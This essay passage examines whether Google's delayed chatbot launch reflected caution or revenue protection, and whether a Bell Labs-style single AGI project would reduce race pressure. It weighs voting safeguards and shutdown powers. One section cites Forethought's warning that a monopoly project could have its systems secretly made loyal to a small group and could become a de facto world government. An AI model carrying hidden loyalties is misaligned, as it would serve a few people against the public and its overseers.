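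Google also waited to release its chatbots. It described one, Meena, in January 2020 and a more advanced one, LaMDA, in May 2021, but offered neither as a product to the general public. Crouse (2025) reports in *Google's Hassabis* that Hassabis said laboratories had capabilities similar to ChatGPT's before OpenAI released it. Hassabis told Abram that Google had "fairly equivalent systems at the time".

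OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March, less than four months after ChatGPT's release. That April, Google announced that it would merge its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the merger brought together the computing power needed to train leading models. At Davos in early 2026, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said the laboratory was getting used to putting its models into products "more and more quickly".

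#### Was Google cautious, or protecting its revenue?

There is direct evidence that developers were cautious. When Google's researchers described Meena, they gave safety and bias as reasons for not offering a public demonstration. In January 2022 they published the methods they had used to make LaMDA's answers less harmful and better supported by evidence. This is the kind of evidence that would support the final claim of the Bell Labs argument, because it shows engineers using a delay to improve the technology. Hassabis also told Abram that the developers were very aware of their systems' flaws.

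Google also had a financial reason to wait. A search page earns money from advertisements, and a chatbot that gives a direct answer leaves less room for them. Hassabis calls Google's position a "classic innovator's dilemma", in which a company must risk damaging its existing business to build the next one. He told Fortune that if Google doesn't disrupt itself, someone else will.

Some statements fit both explanations. According to CNBC, Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told employees in December 2022 that Google had to move more conservatively than a start-up because of the risk to its reputation. To keep a good reputation, Google has to protect users from false or offensive answers, but a good reputation also protects its search revenue.

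Google's release of Bard weakens the case for caution, because the competition had changed much more than the technology. Chatbots still made things up at the time, and Hassabis told Abram in 2026 that developers had not completely fixed the problem. The New York Times reported in January 2023 that Google planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept in releasing AI.

Google's earlier caution may still have been sincere. Once millions of people were using ChatGPT, Google could protect fewer people by keeping its own chatbot private. ChatGPT's release also gave Google new evidence about how people would use such a system and what harm it might do. And Google may have misjudged demand. Hassabis says none of the leading laboratories expected ChatGPT to become so popular, because they were too focused on its faults to see that people would find it useful for summaries and brainstorming.

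All three explanations probably contributed. Google's case supports the idea of careful delay better than AT&T's treatment of the answering machine does, because Google continued its research and published safety improvements. But only internal records of why managers rejected each proposed release could show how much weight they gave to harm.

The case is better evidence that rivals speed up deployment, and it shows how quickly a company can lose the freedom to wait. Google never had a monopoly in AI, although it had one in search. Goldstein and Salib point out that Google looked like the obvious future AI monopolist in 2017 because it had the transformer, plenty of money and huge data centers, yet OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. In September 2025 Judge Mehta declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI companies had begun to compete with its search engine.

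Waiting also had a disadvantage for safety. Hassabis told Abram that developers cannot fully understand their systems until millions of people have tested them. A developer could learn some of what it needs to know from a limited trial, as Bell Labs did with its experimental telephone exchange in Morris, Illinois. But a small trial might miss rare failures and unusual kinds of misuse.

### Objections to using Bell Labs as a model

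#### A monopolist may study capability instead of safety

Most research at Bell Labs was meant to make the telephone network better or cheaper. A monopoly AI developer might likewise spend its secure income on making its models more capable. According to Forethought's 2024 analysis, a single Western project could combine the computing power of several companies, which might speed up development, although bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow it down.

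The founders could respond by reserving part of the budget for safety research. This might be hard to enforce, since California's regulators never managed to separate research for telephone customers cleanly from research for Western Electric's products. Safety research would be similarly hard to separate from product development. For instance, training a model on people's ratings of its answers can make it both less harmful and more useful, so a manager could classify the work as either.

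Telephone service is more useful when it is reliable, which partly explains why Bell Labs did so much work on reliability. AI developers have a similar commercial reason to stop models from ignoring instructions or inventing facts, but less reason to study dangers that have not yet caused customers trouble. A reserved budget would help most with research on those dangers, provided that people outside the project decided which work qualified.

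#### Secure funding does not create a motive for care

Suppose a developer can spend $1 billion on tests that lower the chance of a serious accident from 5% to 1%. If an accident would cost the developer $50 billion, the tests save it $2 billion on average, so it has a financial reason to run them. Now suppose it has a rival, and the time spent testing cuts its chance of winning a $100 billion market from 50% to 45%. The tests then cost it $6 billion on average, including the $1 billion spent on them, and this financial reason to skip them is called race pressure.

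Removing the rival solves the problem only if the developer would pay for the accident. If most of the damage fell on other people and the developer would lose only $10 billion, the tests would save it just $0.4 billion, and it would have a financial reason to skip them even without a competitor.

UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a mathematical model in which adding companies makes a race riskier. Dziuda, one of the researchers, says this happens when the rewards for being first are enormous. The model explains how competition can cause harm, but it does not measure how AI companies behave.

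Competition can also encourage safety. According to Forethought's 2024 analysis, rivals examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and try to make safer products when customers can tell the difference. A monopolist would lose these incentives. A lack of rivals did not always make AT&T patient, either. It launched Picturephone before it had good evidence of demand.

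Some alternatives would reduce race pressure without creating a monopoly. Hassabis worries about a "race to the bottom" among the top laboratories and wants regulation that can keep up with the technology, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he has proposed an industry-funded standards body, with which companies would at first voluntarily share their models up to 30 days before release. This is far shorter than the five years between Bell Labs' trial exchange and its first commercial one, but every participating company would face the same wait.

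Felstead wants American law to make it easier for companies to test each other's models, report accidents and agree to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold. Companies may avoid such agreements because antitrust law generally forbids competitors from jointly limiting what they produce. OpenAI and Anthropic have already tested each other's models in a pilot program. These measures would give developers a motive or an obligation to be careful, which a monopoly alone would not do. But companies could leave a voluntary system when it became expensive.

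#### Unchecked power is a danger of its own

A monopoly on AGI could be far more dangerous than a telephone monopoly, which could overcharge customers and keep out competitors. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if AI progress were fast enough, the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government. Forethought also warned in 2024 that a single project would make a coup easier, because fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice if someone had secretly made its systems loyal to a small group.

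Forethought's proposal for an international project includes several safeguards. The members would divide the encrypted model weights among themselves, and the leaders of each founding country could shut down the data centers. Deploying a model would require a two-thirds majority, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, could block a release but not approve one alone. It could still make ordinary decisions by itself, since those would need only a simple majority.

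The voting rule is an advantage over the Bell System because it makes delay the default. Regulators could refuse to let AT&T recover a cost, but they had little control over what Bell Labs studied. The history also gives reasons for doubt, since regulators seldom examined the license contract closely and the Department of Defense took AT&T's side in both antitrust cases.

The US government eventually broke up AT&T, and it could do so because a court could enforce its orders against a telephone company. Correcting an AGI project that governments owned and relied on for their security would probably be much harder.

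#### Rivals abroad would remain

Amodei raised this objection at Davos when the moderator suggested that he could just slow down. He said that "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. His preferred solution is to stop selling them advanced chips. Competition would then be mainly between companies such as his and Hassabis's, and he was confident that the two of them could work something out.

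Merging the Western developers would end the race among them but could intensify the one with China. Forethought's 2024 analysis suggests that China might respond by centralizing its own development and trying harder to steal the merged project's models. A larger Western lead would leave more time for caution, but the project might have to hurry at first to gain that lead. Its leaders, having promised to beat China, might then find it politically difficult to stop.

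This limits how much we can learn from the Bell System. Bell Labs could spend twenty years on electronic switching because nobody else was about to serve AT&T's customers. A Western project with a three-month lead could pause for about three months before a rival caught up. Forethought asks only for pauses of a few months at a time, so even a small lead might be worth having. But it would not allow the decades of patient research that people admire at Bell Labs.

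Forethought's draft treaty also invites China to join as a non-founding member. But non-founding members and private companies together could buy only 23% of the project, so China could never outvote the United States. A government that expected AGI to determine its future security would have little reason to accept those terms unless it was already losing the race.
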